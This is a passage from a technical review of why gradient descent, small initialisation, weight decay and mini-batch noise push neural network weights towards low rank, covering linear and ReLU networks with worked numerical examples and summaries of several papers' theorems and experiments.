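Stöger and Soltanolkotabi's error bound also grows with α. They contrast their result with the theory of very large initial weights, where the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear model in its parameters. Gradient descent from such large weights does not recover the low-rank matrix, even approximately.

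Larger initial weights have less effect on the other two theorems. In Razin and Cohen's problem, multiplying the initial matrix by a positive number does not change the sign of its determinant, so the divergence remains. However, smaller initial weights contributed to the effect in their simulations, which used finite steps and initial weights that were not always balanced. For Ji and Telgarsky's classifiers, larger initial weights delay the approach to low rank but do not prevent it. Making the initial weights 10 times larger makes D 100 times larger, so each layer's squared norm must grow 100 times as much to reach the same stable rank.

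The scale of initialisation can determine whether the weights are close to low rank without changing the function the network learns. *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks* (Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, 2023) solves a regression problem in which the first layer starts with orthogonal rows at a scale set by γ and the second layer starts at zero. For every γ, training reaches the same function, which has the smallest Frobenius norm among those that fit the data. However, the first layer's final singular values depend on γ. For k outputs, the first k are √(√(s² + γ²) + γ), where s is the corresponding singular value of the learned function, and the rest are √(2γ).

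Suppose there are 100 inputs and one output, and s = 4. With γ = 0.01, the first layer has one singular value of about 2.00 and 99 of about 0.14, so its stable rank is about 1.5. With γ = 100, all 100 singular values are about 14.1, and the stable rank is almost 100. Varre and colleagues also point out that a balanced start would not show this difference, because at any scale it limits the first layer's rank to the number of outputs.

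In classification simulations with several outputs, the three-layer model of *The Implicit Bias of Depth* also converged to logits of higher effective rank when the initial scale was larger. For matrix completion, Arora and colleagues found that smaller initial weights brought depth-2 solutions closer to low rank but had no visible effect at depth 3 or 4. They suggest that depth 2 might match the greater depths, but only with initial weights far smaller than is normal in deep learning.

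## Proofs for nonlinear networks, and where the bias fails

Unlike a linear network, a nonlinear network has no single product matrix whose singular values we can track in a proof. A two-layer ReLU network computes f(x) = Vσ(Wx), where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, and the neuron is active on an input x if the dot product of its row and x is positive. On any one input, the network acts as the matrix V·D(x)·W, where D(x) is diagonal, with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one.

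Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and V = (1, 1). On the input (1, 1), both neurons are active and the network acts as the matrix (1, 1). On (1, −1), only the first neuron is active and the network acts as (1, 0). The matrix therefore depends on the input, and it changes abruptly whenever training switches a neuron on or off.

Balzano and colleagues list several other properties that the linear proofs use and nonlinear networks lack. In a linear network, rotating the output of one layer and undoing the rotation in the next leaves the function unchanged, but a ReLU between the layers breaks this symmetry. Neighbouring layers no longer align, and the gradient is no longer exactly low-rank. It is also unclear how singular values change when a matrix passes through a typical nonlinearity.

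Even a single ReLU neuron is difficult to analyse. It gets no gradient from examples on which it is inactive, so where training ends depends on which examples stay active. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of data, two of which are the extremes. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal, training finds the solution with the smallest norm, as in linear regression. In the worst case, no such rule holds, as Vardi and Shamir showed with three examples in three dimensions.

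Lai and colleagues prove that, for random inputs with many dimensions, the endpoint is close but not equal to the shortest solution. With n examples and d independent features of equal variance, the distance is of order √(n/d). For 100 examples and a million features, this is 0.01 times some constant.

### Two data points that defeat the bias

A single neuron has one row of weights, so a bias towards low rank can appear only with two or more neurons. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2023), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, found a counterexample with two neurons, two inputs and two outputs. The training inputs x₁ and x₂ are unit vectors between 90 and 180 degrees apart, and the targets y₁ and y₂ are linearly independent unit vectors. Gradient flow trains both layers on the squared loss. Since the targets are independent, the output layer V must have rank 2 in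 any exact fit, so only the first layer W could have rank 1.

A rank-1 fit does exist. For an angle of 120 degrees, let x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (−0.5, 0.87). Suppose the first neuron has weights x₁ − x₂ = (1.5, −0.87) and the second has the opposite weights. Before the ReLU, the first neuron's values on x₁ and x₂ are 1.5 and −1.5, and the second's are −1.5 and 1.5. After the ReLU, each neuron is active on only one input, with output 1.5. Setting the columns of V to y₁/1.5 and y₂/1.5 then fits both targets. The same construction works for any two inputs that point in different directions.

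The low-rank solution in this counterexample exists only because a ReLU can raise the rank of a matrix. A linear network of the same size has no rank-1 fit to these targets.

Gradient flow does not reach the rank-1 fit because of how each neuron moves. The gradient for a neuron is a weighted sum of the inputs on which it is active, so a neuron active only on x₁ moves along x₁, and a neuron inactive on both inputs never moves again. A rank-1 fit requires the two rows of W to point in exactly opposite directions, with one neuron active only on x₁ and the other only on x₂.

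The neuron that ends up active only on x₁ either was active only on x₁ from the start or was once active on both inputs and then crossed the line perpendicular to x₂. Once it is active only on x₁, it moves along x₁. If it starts near zero, it must therefore end up pointing between x₁ and that perpendicular. With x₁ at 0 degrees and x₂ at 120 degrees, this range is 0 to 30 degrees, and the other neuron's range is 90 to 120 degrees. The two rows are then at most about 120 degrees apart, well below the 180 degrees that rank 1 requires.

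The starting weights do not have to be tiny. The proof uses one conserved number per neuron, the squared length of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights, instead of the conserved matrices used for linear networks. To produce a target of length 1, the incoming weights must grow to a length of at least 0.87. At 120 degrees, the theorem therefore allows starting lengths of up to 0.43 for the incoming weights and 0.5 for the outgoing weights. Any run that starts within these limits and fits the data ends with a W of rank 2.

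A matrix of rank 2 can still be almost rank 1, so Timor and colleagues also bound the angle between the rows and their lengths. For this theorem the outgoing weights start at zero and the incoming weights start small, in random directions. If one neuron starts active only on x₁ and the other only on x₂, gradient flow fits the data and the bounds hold. When the inputs are θ radians apart, a random neuron is active only on x₁ with probability θ/2π, and only on x₂ with the same probability. Either neuron can take either role, so the probability of this outcome is at least

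2(θ/2π)².

At 120 degrees this is 2 × (1/3)², or about 0.22. It ranges from 0.125 for inputs just over 90 degrees apart to 0.5 for nearly opposite inputs.

The distance of these solutions from rank 1 depends on the angle θ between the inputs. At 120 degrees, the theorem guarantees only that the rows are between 60 and 150 degrees apart and have lengths between 0.87 and 1.42, so the stable rank could be as low as 1.05. If the initialisation is very small, the rows end up almost equal to x₁ and x₂, and the stable rank of W is approximately 2/(1 + |cos θ|). This is 1.33 at 120 degrees, almost 2 near 90 degrees and almost 1 near 180 degrees, so the counterexample is strongest when the inputs are nearly perpendicular.

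Timor and colleagues ran a simulation with inputs about 90.6 degrees apart, where the effect should be close to its largest. They trained 288 networks from initial weights of length 0.0001, and 79 reached a loss below 0.0001. All 79 had rank 2, with stable ranks well above 1. Many of the others could not have fitted the data, because at this angle at least one neuron has a 44% chance of starting inactive on both inputs.

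The counterexample is small, but its conditions are not unusual, because two random directions in the plane are more than 90 degrees apart half the time. Timor and colleagues add that their proof technique extends to wider networks trained on two examples, but it does not cover larger datasets.

### Depth and small norms

The same paper proves that low rank does appear in deep ReLU networks if their parameters have the smallest possible norm. The regression result assumes that all targets are positive, that at least one input of length at most 1 has a target of at least 1, and that some k-layer network fits the data with weight matrices each of Frobenius norm at most B. Under these assumptions, in the network with k′ > k layers that fits the data with the smallest parameter norm, the ratio of a weight matrix's largest singular value to its Frobenius norm averages at least (1/B)^(k/k′) over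 the layers, whatever the width. This ratio is one over the square root of the matrix's stable rank.

In the 2022 preprint, Timor and colleagues sketch the proof, which for k = 3, B = 4 and k′ = 30 runs as follows:

1. Scale down the three layers of the shallow network and add 27 layers with one neuron each, which scale the output back up. The scaling can be chosen so that every layer has a norm of at most 4^(3/30), or about 1.15.
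2. The network with the smallest norm has the same Frobenius norm in every layer, so this norm is also at most 1.15.
3. This network turns an input of length at most 1 into an output of at least 1. The product of the layers' largest singular values is therefore at least 1, and so is their average.
4. The average ratio is then at least 1/1.15, or about 0.87.

In binary classification, outputs can also be negative. A single ReLU neuron cannot pass on both signs, so each extra layer needs two neurons, and the bound is weaker. The table shows the stable rank that each bound implies for k = 3 and B = 4 if all layers have the same ratio.

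| Layers | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.00 | 6.60 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 3.64 |
| 30 | 1.32 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 2.15 |

The bounds apply to an average, so individual layers can be exceptions. In the regression case with 100 layers, about four layers could still have high rank.

Neither theorem shows that training finds the network with the smallest norm. For regression with ReLU networks, gradient flow is not known to be biased towards small norms, so weight decay would have to supply that bias, and even then training might not reach the smallest-norm network. For classification with the logistic loss, earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky shows that once the loss is low enough, the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. This problem is to find the parameters with the smallest norm that classify every example with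 a margin of at least 1. The theorem on classification assumes that the KKT point is the optimum, but a KKT point is only guaranteed to satisfy the first-order conditions for optimality and may not be the optimum.

### Leaky ReLU networks on nearly orthogonal data

This assumption is unnecessary for one type of network and data. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer classifiers with one output and the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant γ between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero. Training changes only the first layer. Each of the m neurons has a fixed outgoing weight of 1/√m or −1/√m, and is called positive or negative according to the sign of that weight.

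The inputs must be nearly orthogonal. If they all have the same length, the condition is

‖x‖² ≥ 3γ⁻³ · n · max |⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩|,

where n is the number of examples and the maximum is over pairs of different inputs. Frei and colleagues prove that every KKT point is then the unique optimum, and that gradient flow converges to it in direction from any starting point. At the optimum all positive neurons have identical weights, as do all negative neurons. The weight matrix therefore has rank at most 2, however many neurons there are.

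The neurons coincide because, at a KKT point, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs. The coefficients of two positive neurons can differ only through the slope of the activation on each input, which is 1 or γ. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the product of a neuron's weights with an input depends mostly on that input's own term in the sum, and this term determines the product's sign. So all positive neurons have slope 1 on examples of the positive class and slope γ on the others, and therefore have the same weights.

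The resulting classifier has a linear decision boundary, although the network could represent far more complicated ones. If the m₁ positive neurons share the weights v and the m₂ negative neurons share the weights u, the output is positive exactly when m₁v·x is greater than m₂u·x. When m₁ = m₂ and γ = 0.1, the margin of this linear classifier is at least 55% of the largest possible.

Whether this simplicity helps depends on the task. For two Gaussian clusters, one per class, a linear boundary is optimal. Frei and colleagues also consider four clusters, two in one class centred at ±μ₁ and two in the other centred at ±μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are orthogonal and of equal length. Every linear classifier has a test error of 50% on this task, so the network that gradient flow finds does no better than chance on new data, even though it fits the training data perfectly.

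These results describe the limit of infinite training time, but a separate theorem shows that most of the fall in rank can happen in a single step. The theorem covers gradient descent with a smoothed leaky ReLU and very small random initial weights. With 512 neurons and 10,000 input dimensions, the initial weights have a stable rank of about 340. After one step, the stable rank is below a constant that does not depend on the number of neurons, dimensions or examples, and it stays below it for the rest of training.

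The reason is that, when the weights are tiny, all examples have almost the same influence on the loss and all neurons have almost the same slope. The first gradient for every neuron is then close to a multiple of one vector, the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1. The gradient of the whole weight matrix is therefore nearly rank 1, and it is much larger than the initial weights.

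*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) extends the theory of gradient descent to non-smooth activations. For nearly orthogonal data, it proves that the stable rank converges to 1 with leaky ReLU, but with ordinary ReLU it proves only that the stable rank stays below a constant. Frei and colleagues likewise expect that the linear decision boundary may not carry over to ReLU.

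Near-orthogonality is a severe restriction. For Gaussian inputs and a fixed γ, the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. Even ignoring the constants, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would need more than two billion dimensions, but each image has only 3,072. The constants raise the requirement further. With γ = 0.1, 100 examples and inputs of length 1, no two inputs may have an inner product above about 0.000003. Random directions need about 100 billion dimensions to be this close to orthogonal.

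Low rank can still appear outside these conditions. Frei and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, using stochastic gradient descent. With the default initialisation, the stable rank of the weights never fell below 74 in a million steps. With initial weights 50 times smaller, it quickly fell to 3.25 and rose above 10 only once the network began to overfit. Training and test accuracy followed essentially the same course in both cases, so the smaller initialisation lowered the rank without visibly improving accuracy.

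### Convolutional filters and noisy backgrounds

A convolutional network applies the same weight vectors, called filters, to every patch of an image. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data*, study what rank the matrix of filters reaches when noise hides a simple structure in the images. By intrinsic dimension they mean the rank of the clean data, which is unrelated to the number of random directions needed for training.

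In their model, each image consists of several patches. Some are object patches, drawn from K possible vectors for each of two classes. The 2K vectors are orthonormal, so the clean data has rank 2K. The other patches are Gaussian noise orthogonal to the object vectors. The network has two layers, and only the first is trained. Its activation is a ReLU with a smooth polynomial section just above zero. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and minimises the logistic loss.

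Zhang and colleagues prove that, for large enough T, the stable rank of the filters after T steps differs from 2K by at most a constant divided by log T. Convergence is slow, since halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. The test loss also becomes small.

They also identify the subspace. For each of the 2K object vectors, only the filter of the matching class that had the largest product with it at the start grows in its direction. The other filters stay small, and none of them learns much from the noise. This filter outgrows the others because of the polynomial section of the activation. If this section is cubic, a filter with twice as large a product with an object vector grows about four times as fast in that direction at first. All the filters that grow reach about the same length, so the stable rank is close to the ordinary rank of the clean data.

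It takes much less noise to affect the stable rank of the data than that of the filters. The stable rank of the data stays near 2K only while the typical length of a noise patch is below a constant. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantee for the filters holds up to a length of about n^(1/3) in the cubic case, which is ten times the limit for the data with n = 1,000 examples.

In tests on real images, Zhang and colleagues reduced MNIST digits to 10, 20 or 30 principal components and added a border of random noise. They then counted the singular values above 1% of the largest, for both the data and the filters. As the noise increased, the count for the data rose sharply, but the count for the filters stayed close to the number of principal components.

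This low rank comes partly from the data, which determine the number 2K, and partly from gradient descent, which keeps the noise out of the filters when it starts from small weights. The proof needs even more dimensions than the one for leaky ReLU, because the dimension of a patch must grow at least as fast as the fourth power of both the number of examples and the number of filters. With 100 examples, this already means 100 million dimensions per patch, before constants and logarithmic factors.

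### Smooth activations and a fixed subspace

The theorem of Xu and colleagues on weight updates covers a two-layer network with a smooth activation, such as GELU or SiLU. The network has d inputs, K < d/2 outputs and at least d hidden neurons. Full-batch gradient descent trains the first layer on the squared loss while the second stays fixed. The first layer starts with orthogonal columns of small length ε. The inputs are whitened, meaning their features are uncorrelated and equally large. Whitening requires at least as many examples as features, so the theorem covers very different data from the results on nearly orthogonal inputs.

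For a network with d inputs and K classes, the initial weights and the first gradient determine a subspace of d − 2K dimensions in which the weights should change little. In coordinates that separate this subspace from the rest, the weight matrix divides into four blocks. If there are also d hidden neurons, one block has size 2K × 2K and holds most of the change. For images with 784 pixels and ten classes, this 20 × 20 block contains 400 of the matrix's 614,656 entries.

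The theorem bounds how far each step can move the other three blocks. The bound is small if the gradient's top K singular directions stay close to those of the first gradient and its remaining singular values are small, but the theorem does not prove that either condition lasts. To obtain a bound that shrinks over time, Xu and colleagues add assumptions based on their experiments, including that the gradient decays exponentially, and they acknowledge that these assumptions are strict. The proof therefore describes low-rank updates under certain conditions, but does not show that the weights themselves become low-rank.

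Smoothness matters because a smooth activation is almost linear close to zero. With small initial weights, the first gradient is therefore almost the same as in a linear network, and all but its K largest singular values are at most of order ε. A ReLU has a kink at zero however small the weights are, so neurons still switch on and off, and the remaining singular values do not shrink with ε. Consistent with this, in four-layer networks trained on synthetic data, the middle d − 2K singular directions changed much more slowly with three smooth activations than with ReLU and two of its variants.

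Xu and colleagues also tested deeper networks with smooth activations, unwhitened inputs, the cross-entropy loss and other optimisers. Most of the change still fell within the predicted blocks, though the share was smaller with Adam and Muon.

They then built a four-layer network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with inner layers of width 20 instead of 784. It almost matched the full network's test accuracy when it started in the predicted subspace, but did noticeably worse when it started in a random subspace of the same size. In an image classifier with pretrained convolutional layers, replacing the final layers in a similar way worked well when all layers were trained, but lowered accuracy by about 5 to 10 percentage points when the convolutional layers stayed frozen.

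### What the proofs assume

The table compares the conditions of the main results. Here n is the number of examples, d is the input dimension (the patch dimension for the convolutional network), and m is the number of neurons or filters.

| Result | Data | Activation | Width | Loss | Initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample with two inputs | 90 to 180 degrees apart | ReLU | 2 | Squared | Small |
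| Deep networks with the smallest norm | Any that a shallower network fits, with mild conditions on size | ReLU | At least that of the shallower network | Squared or logistic | Not used |
| Rank at most 2 in the limit | Nearly orthogonal, d at least of order n² | Leaky ReLU | Any, with neurons of both signs | Logistic or exponential | Any |
| Low stable rank after one step | Nearly orthogonal, d at least of order n² | Smoothed leaky ReLU | Any | Logistic | Very small |
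| Filters that match the clean data | Orthogonal object patches plus noise, d at least of order n⁴ | Smoothed ReLU | At most of order d^(1/4) | Logistic | Small |
| Updates in a fixed subspace | Whitened, with few outputs | Smooth | At least d | Squared | Small and orthogonal |

The last four results analyse the training process, but only for two-layer networks in which just the first layer is trained. The results on deep networks describe the solution with the smallest norm and do not show whether training reaches it. No theorem in the table shows that training all the layers of a deep nonlinear network leads to low rank.

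Balzano and colleagues conclude in their 2026 overview that the theory is "almost entirely limited to the setting of deep linear networks", although experiments find low-rank structure in many nonlinear ones. They note that existing proofs of low-rank gradients in deep nonlinear networks rely on restrictive conditions, including particular loss functions, small batches and a "reversible" architecture.

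## Weight decay and mini-batch noise as causes of low rank

Most of the proofs above derive low rank from small initial weights or special data, without an explicit penalty. In practice, people usually train with weight decay, which adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. In a deep network, this penalty favours low rank even though it has no rank term, and for a linear network we can calculate how strongly.

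### The penalty on a product of matrices

If a chain of L numbers must multiply to s, the sum of their squares is smallest when the numbers are equal, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Each number is then s^(1/L), and the sum of squares is L·s^(2/L). For example, with four numbers and s = 16, the choice 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 has a sum of squares of 16, whereas 16 × 1 × 1 × 1 has a sum of 259.

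The same holds for each singular value of a product of L matrices. If the inner layers are wide enough, the smallest total squared norm of any L factors with product A is

L · Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L), where the σᵢ are the singular values of A.

Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, show why training with weight decay ends at an equal split. Let C(A) be the loss on the data. Wherever the gradient of the penalised loss vanishes, layer k satisfies

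2λWₖ = −(W_L ⋯ Wₖ₊₁)ᵀ · ∇C(A) · (Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ W₁)ᵀ.

Multiplying the equation for layer k on the right by Wₖᵀ gives an expression for 2λWₖWₖᵀ. Multiplying the equation for layer k + 1 on the left by Wₖ₊₁ᵀ gives the same expression for 2λWₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁. Hence WₖWₖᵀ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁, which is the balance condition from the proofs for linear networks. Those proofs needed the initial weights to supply this condition, but here the penalty enforces it. Under this condition, a singular value σ of the product appears as σ^(1/L) in every layer.

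Training the factors with weight decay therefore amounts to minimising C(A) + λL Σ σᵢ^(2/L), a penalty built from the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm. Suppose two matrices fit the data equally well, one with singular values 1 and 1, the other with 2.5 and 0. At depth 2 the sums are 2 and 2.5, so the penalty is lower for the rank-2 matrix. At depth 3 they are 2 and 1.84, and at depth 4 they are 2 and 1.58, so it is lower for the rank-1 matrix. As depth grows, the sums approach the ranks. With a single layer the exponent is 2 and the sums are 2 and 6.25, so the penalty favours spreading the matrix over both directions.

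Beyond depth 2 the penalty is no longer convex, and the penalised loss can have local minima of several ranks. The zero matrix is always one of them. Wang and Jacot prove that matrix completion also always has a local minimum with the lowest rank that can fit the data, and that this minimum fits the data more closely as λ goes to zero. But gradient descent may stop at a minimum of higher rank.

### A rank for nonlinear functions

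To extend this to ReLU networks, we need a notion of rank for nonlinear functions. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, defines the bottleneck rank of a function as the smallest k for which we can compute it by mapping the input to k numbers and then mapping those numbers to the output. Both maps must be piecewise linear, as all ReLU networks are. For example, a piecewise linear function of 50 inputs that depends only on their largest and smallest values has a bottleneck rank of at most 2. For a linear map, the bottleneck rank is the ordinary rank.

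Jacot studies the smallest squared parameter norm with which a network of depth L can represent a function. A function's bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which it can be computed in two stages, the first mapping the input to k numbers and the second mapping those numbers to the output. In a very deep network, a few layers can compute each stage, while the layers in between pass on the k numbers unchanged. A k × k identity matrix has a squared norm of k, so the total squared norm is about kL plus a constant. The smallest squared norm divided by L is therefore at most the bottleneck rank in the limit of infinite depth.

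Jacot also proves that the limiting cost is at least the Jacobian rank, which is the highest rank of the function's matrix of derivatives at any point. The Jacobian and bottleneck ranks are equal for any linear map with an invertible piecewise linear function before and after it, but they can differ for other functions. For example, the identity function on a circle has Jacobian rank 1, because the circle is locally a line, but bottleneck rank 2, because a single continuous coordinate cannot distinguish all the circle's points. Jacot conjectures that the limiting cost always equals the bottleneck rank.

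This bias can make the rank too low. In matrix completion, a matrix whose rank is too low cannot fit the known entries, but a nonlinear function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite dataset. It can project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, then bend this line through all the targets. For a fixed dataset and enough depth, the network with the lowest penalised loss is therefore close to rank 1, whatever the true function is.

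Such solutions need larger weights as the number of examples grows. If the targets spread over k dimensions, the shortest path through N of them grows like N^(1−1/k). With k = 2, going from 100 examples to 10,000 makes the path ten times as long, so a rank-1 function must be steeper to fit them, which requires larger weights. With enough examples, a function of the true rank can fit the data with smaller weights than any rank-1 function, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with depth. Jacot therefore expects networks to recover the true rank at intermediate depths.

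In one test, Jacot trained a 13-layer network of width 100 on 500 examples of a function from 50 dimensions to 50 with true rank 4. The activations in the middle layers had a rank of about 4. None of the experiments, even those with very deep networks, produced the predicted underestimate of the rank, probably because gradient descent stopped at other local minima.

### Corrections at finite depth

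Rank alone cannot single out a solution, since many functions of equal rank fit the same data. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, therefore expands the cost of a function f in powers of 1/L:

R(f; L) = L·R₀(f) + R₁(f) + R₂(f)/L + …

The first term is the limiting rank times the depth L. For a linear map with non-zero singular values σᵢ, the second is 2 Σ ln σᵢ and the third is 2 Σ (ln σᵢ)²/L. At depth 4, the matrix with singular values 2.5 and 0 gives 4 + 1.83 + 0.42 = 6.25, close to the exact cost of 6.32. The matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a cost of exactly 8, because the logarithms are zero.

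For nonlinear functions, R₁ measures irregularity. Where the derivative matrix reaches the limiting rank, R₁ is at least twice the logarithm of the product of its non-zero singular values. Weight decay then penalises rank with coefficient λL and irregularity with coefficient λ, so rank counts for more relative to irregularity as the depth L increases. Jacot trained networks of various depths on data with true rank 2, and the rank in the middle of the network fell in steps as depth increased. Shallower networks overestimated the rank, and beyond 25 layers training failed and all the weights went to zero.

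Jacot also proves that if the squared parameter norm is at most kL plus a constant, and the function has Jacobian rank k at some point, then almost every weight matrix has k singular values close to 1, while the others shrink like 1/√L. Proving that the activations are also nearly k-dimensional requires a bound on how sensitive the output is to the parameters. Large learning rates can enforce this bound, since training is unstable at very sensitive solutions.

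### Residual networks

The argument about depth relies on the weight-decay penalty for passing k numbers through many layers. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so a block with zero weights passes its input on unchanged and incurs no penalty. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) shows that a preference for low rank can survive because these networks also have an input layer and an output layer without skip connections.

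Let κ be the strength of the penalty on the blocks relative to that on the input and output layers. In an infinitely deep linear network with two matrices per block, a singular value σ costs σ if it is at most κ, and κ(1 + ln(σ/κ)) if it is larger. A network can produce a large σ cheaply by letting every block amplify the signal slightly. In the earlier choice between singular values (1, 1) and (2.5, 0), the costs are:

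| κ | Singular values 1 and 1 | Singular values 2.5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

For large κ the total cost is the nuclear norm, and as κ goes to zero it becomes proportional to the rank. For nonlinear residual networks, Boix-Adsera proves that the cost in the small-κ limit again lies between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank. Ordinary weight decay, with one coefficient for all layers, corresponds to κ = 1. At this value the preference for rank 1 is slight in this example, though it grows if both matrices are scaled up. Boix-Adsera notes that these costs all describe the solution with the smallest norm, which training may not find.

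### A bound from forgetting old updates

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, analyse training itself, with almost no assumptions about the data or the network. They study stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of B examples. With learning rate μ, one step changes a weight matrix as follows:

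W_(t+1) = (1 − 2μλ)W_t − μG_t,

where G_t is the average gradient over the batch. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is the product of a column and a row, so it has rank 1 and G_t has rank at most B. In a convolutional layer, a single example contributes a rank of up to m, the number of patches to which the layer applies its filters.

Now trace the matrix back n steps. It equals (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ times the matrix of n steps ago, plus a weighted sum of n batch gradients. This sum has rank at most mBn, and the old matrix fades exponentially. If the norm of W settles down, then after long training W is within a relative error ε of a matrix with rank at most

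mB · ln(2/ε) / (2μλ).

Halving the batch size halves this bound, as does doubling the learning rate or the weight decay. Without weight decay the bound is infinite, because the contributions of the matrix's initial value and early updates never decay.

The bound does not depend on the width of the network, but it is usually far too large to be informative. Galanti and colleagues trained a fully connected network of width 10,000 on CIFAR-10 with B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. For an error of 30% the bound is about 7,100, which is below the width, but for 10% it is about 11,200. With the more usual values B = 128 and λ = 0.0005, the bound for 10% would be 3.8 million. The theorem also assumes a constant learning rate, but in most of their runs the rate fell tenfold three times, which makes the final bound 1,000 times looser. The proof does not depend on the labels, so the bound applies equally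 to a network that memorises random labels.

The experiments test the direction of these effects, not the size of the bound. Galanti and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs (passes through the data), changing one setting at a time. In each matrix, they counted the singular values above 0.1% of the largest, then averaged the counts over the layers. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay lowered this average. Without weight decay, batch size had very little effect. They found the same pattern with momentum, and in a second convolutional network, a small vision transformer and fully connected networks.

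The count depends partly on the threshold. The singular values fell into two groups, large and small, and the number in each group hardly changed with batch size. Smaller batches made the large values larger and the small ones smaller, so more of the small ones fell below the threshold.

Among networks that fitted the training data perfectly, those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and higher test accuracy. This does not show that low rank improved the accuracy, because batch size also changes the noise in training. Galanti and colleagues describe the effect of low rank on generalisation as "marginal" and say that low rank is probably unnecessary for it.

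### When every batch gradient vanishes

Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, obtain a much smaller bound on the rank for two-layer ReLU networks with one output and the squared loss. If the gradient of the penalised loss with respect to the first layer is zero on every possible batch of a fixed size, that layer has rank at most 2. With ordinary, constant weight decay, the rank is at most 1.

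The proof for constant weight decay is short. If two batches differ in a single example and both have zero gradient, the two differing examples must contribute the same matrix to the gradient. So every example contributes the same matrix, and the weight decay term must cancel it. The first layer is therefore a multiple of this matrix, which has rank 1 because it is the gradient from a single example.

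But this assumption is so strong that the theorem is nearly vacuous. Each row of an example's first-layer gradient is a multiple of that example's input, so if the first layer is proportional to every example's gradient, its rows must be multiples of every input. Unless all the inputs lie on the same line through the origin, the first layer must therefore be zero.

Chen and colleagues also prove a version in which the batch gradients only need to be small. If each gradient has norm at most ε, the first layer is within 2Bε/λ of a rank-1 matrix, where the weight decay penalty is λ/2 times the squared norm. With B = 32 and λ = 0.001, a gradient norm of 0.0001 guarantees only a distance of 6.4, which is a weak guarantee unless the layer's own norm is much larger. The paper derives a generalisation bound from this theorem, so the bound has the same weakness. Its experiments on regression and classification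 support the more modest conclusion that weight decay was necessary for low rank.

### One-way jumps in linear networks

In deep linear networks, mini-batch noise can move training from a higher-rank solution towards a lower-rank one, which weight decay alone cannot do. Wang and Jacot study matrix completion with three or more layers, where each SGD step uses one random known entry. They prove that SGD can jump from a higher-rank solution to the neighbourhood of a lower-rank one, but never jumps back if the learning rate is small enough.

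The rank can jump down because SGD can, by chance, draw entries from only a few columns for a long time, while weight decay shrinks the weights for the other columns almost to zero. The rank does not jump back up because weight decay also changes the growth law for singular values from the linear proofs. With weight decay added, a small singular value σ can grow only if the pull of the data, g, exceeds 2λ/σ^(1−2/L). At depth 2 this threshold is 2λ for every σ. At depth 3 it is 20λ for σ = 0.001 and 200λ for σ = 0.000001, so a singular value that has become small enough stays small.

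Wang and Jacot tested this on the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, ?) and (ε, 1), which has rank 1 only if the missing entry is 1/ε. They trained a three-layer network on it with ε = 0.25, strong weight decay (0.1) and a high learning rate (0.2), and the learned matrix jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. They also copied the network at various times and continued training the copies with weak decay and a low learning rate. Only the copies made after the jump recovered the correct missing value. With ε = 0.1, none of the five three-layer networks jumped to rank 1 within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

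The penalty alone does not explain these jumps. For ε = 0.25, the Schatten formula at depth 3 gives a sum of 4.25^(2/3), or about 2.62, for the rank-1 completion, but 1.98 for a rank-2 completion with 0.5 as the missing entry. When weight decay is weak and both completions fit almost exactly, the rank-2 solution has the lower penalised loss.

The theorem is far from explaining why the jumps happen so quickly. For a 2 × 2 matrix, its lower bound on the probability of a jump within T steps is (1/2)^T, where T is at least of order 1/(λη) and η is the learning rate. With the settings above and ignoring other factors, this is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. The proof also assumes that SGD draws entries independently, but in practice training usually goes through a shuffled dataset, so a jump would have to happen within one epoch. If training continues forever, the rank eventually falls to 1 even when the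 true rank is higher, so the number of steps matters.

### Stationary points and merged models

Weight decay can produce low rank without mini-batch noise if training reaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. Each weight matrix is then proportional to the negative gradient of the data loss with respect to that matrix, so the two have the same rank. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026), in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, apply this to binary classifiers with the logistic loss. In a deep linear network with one output, the error signal that reaches a layer has the same direction for every example. The layer's gradient is therefore a column times a row, so each weight matrix has rank at most 1 at any stationary point. Without weight decay, Ji and Telgarsky proved this only in the limit of infinite training time.

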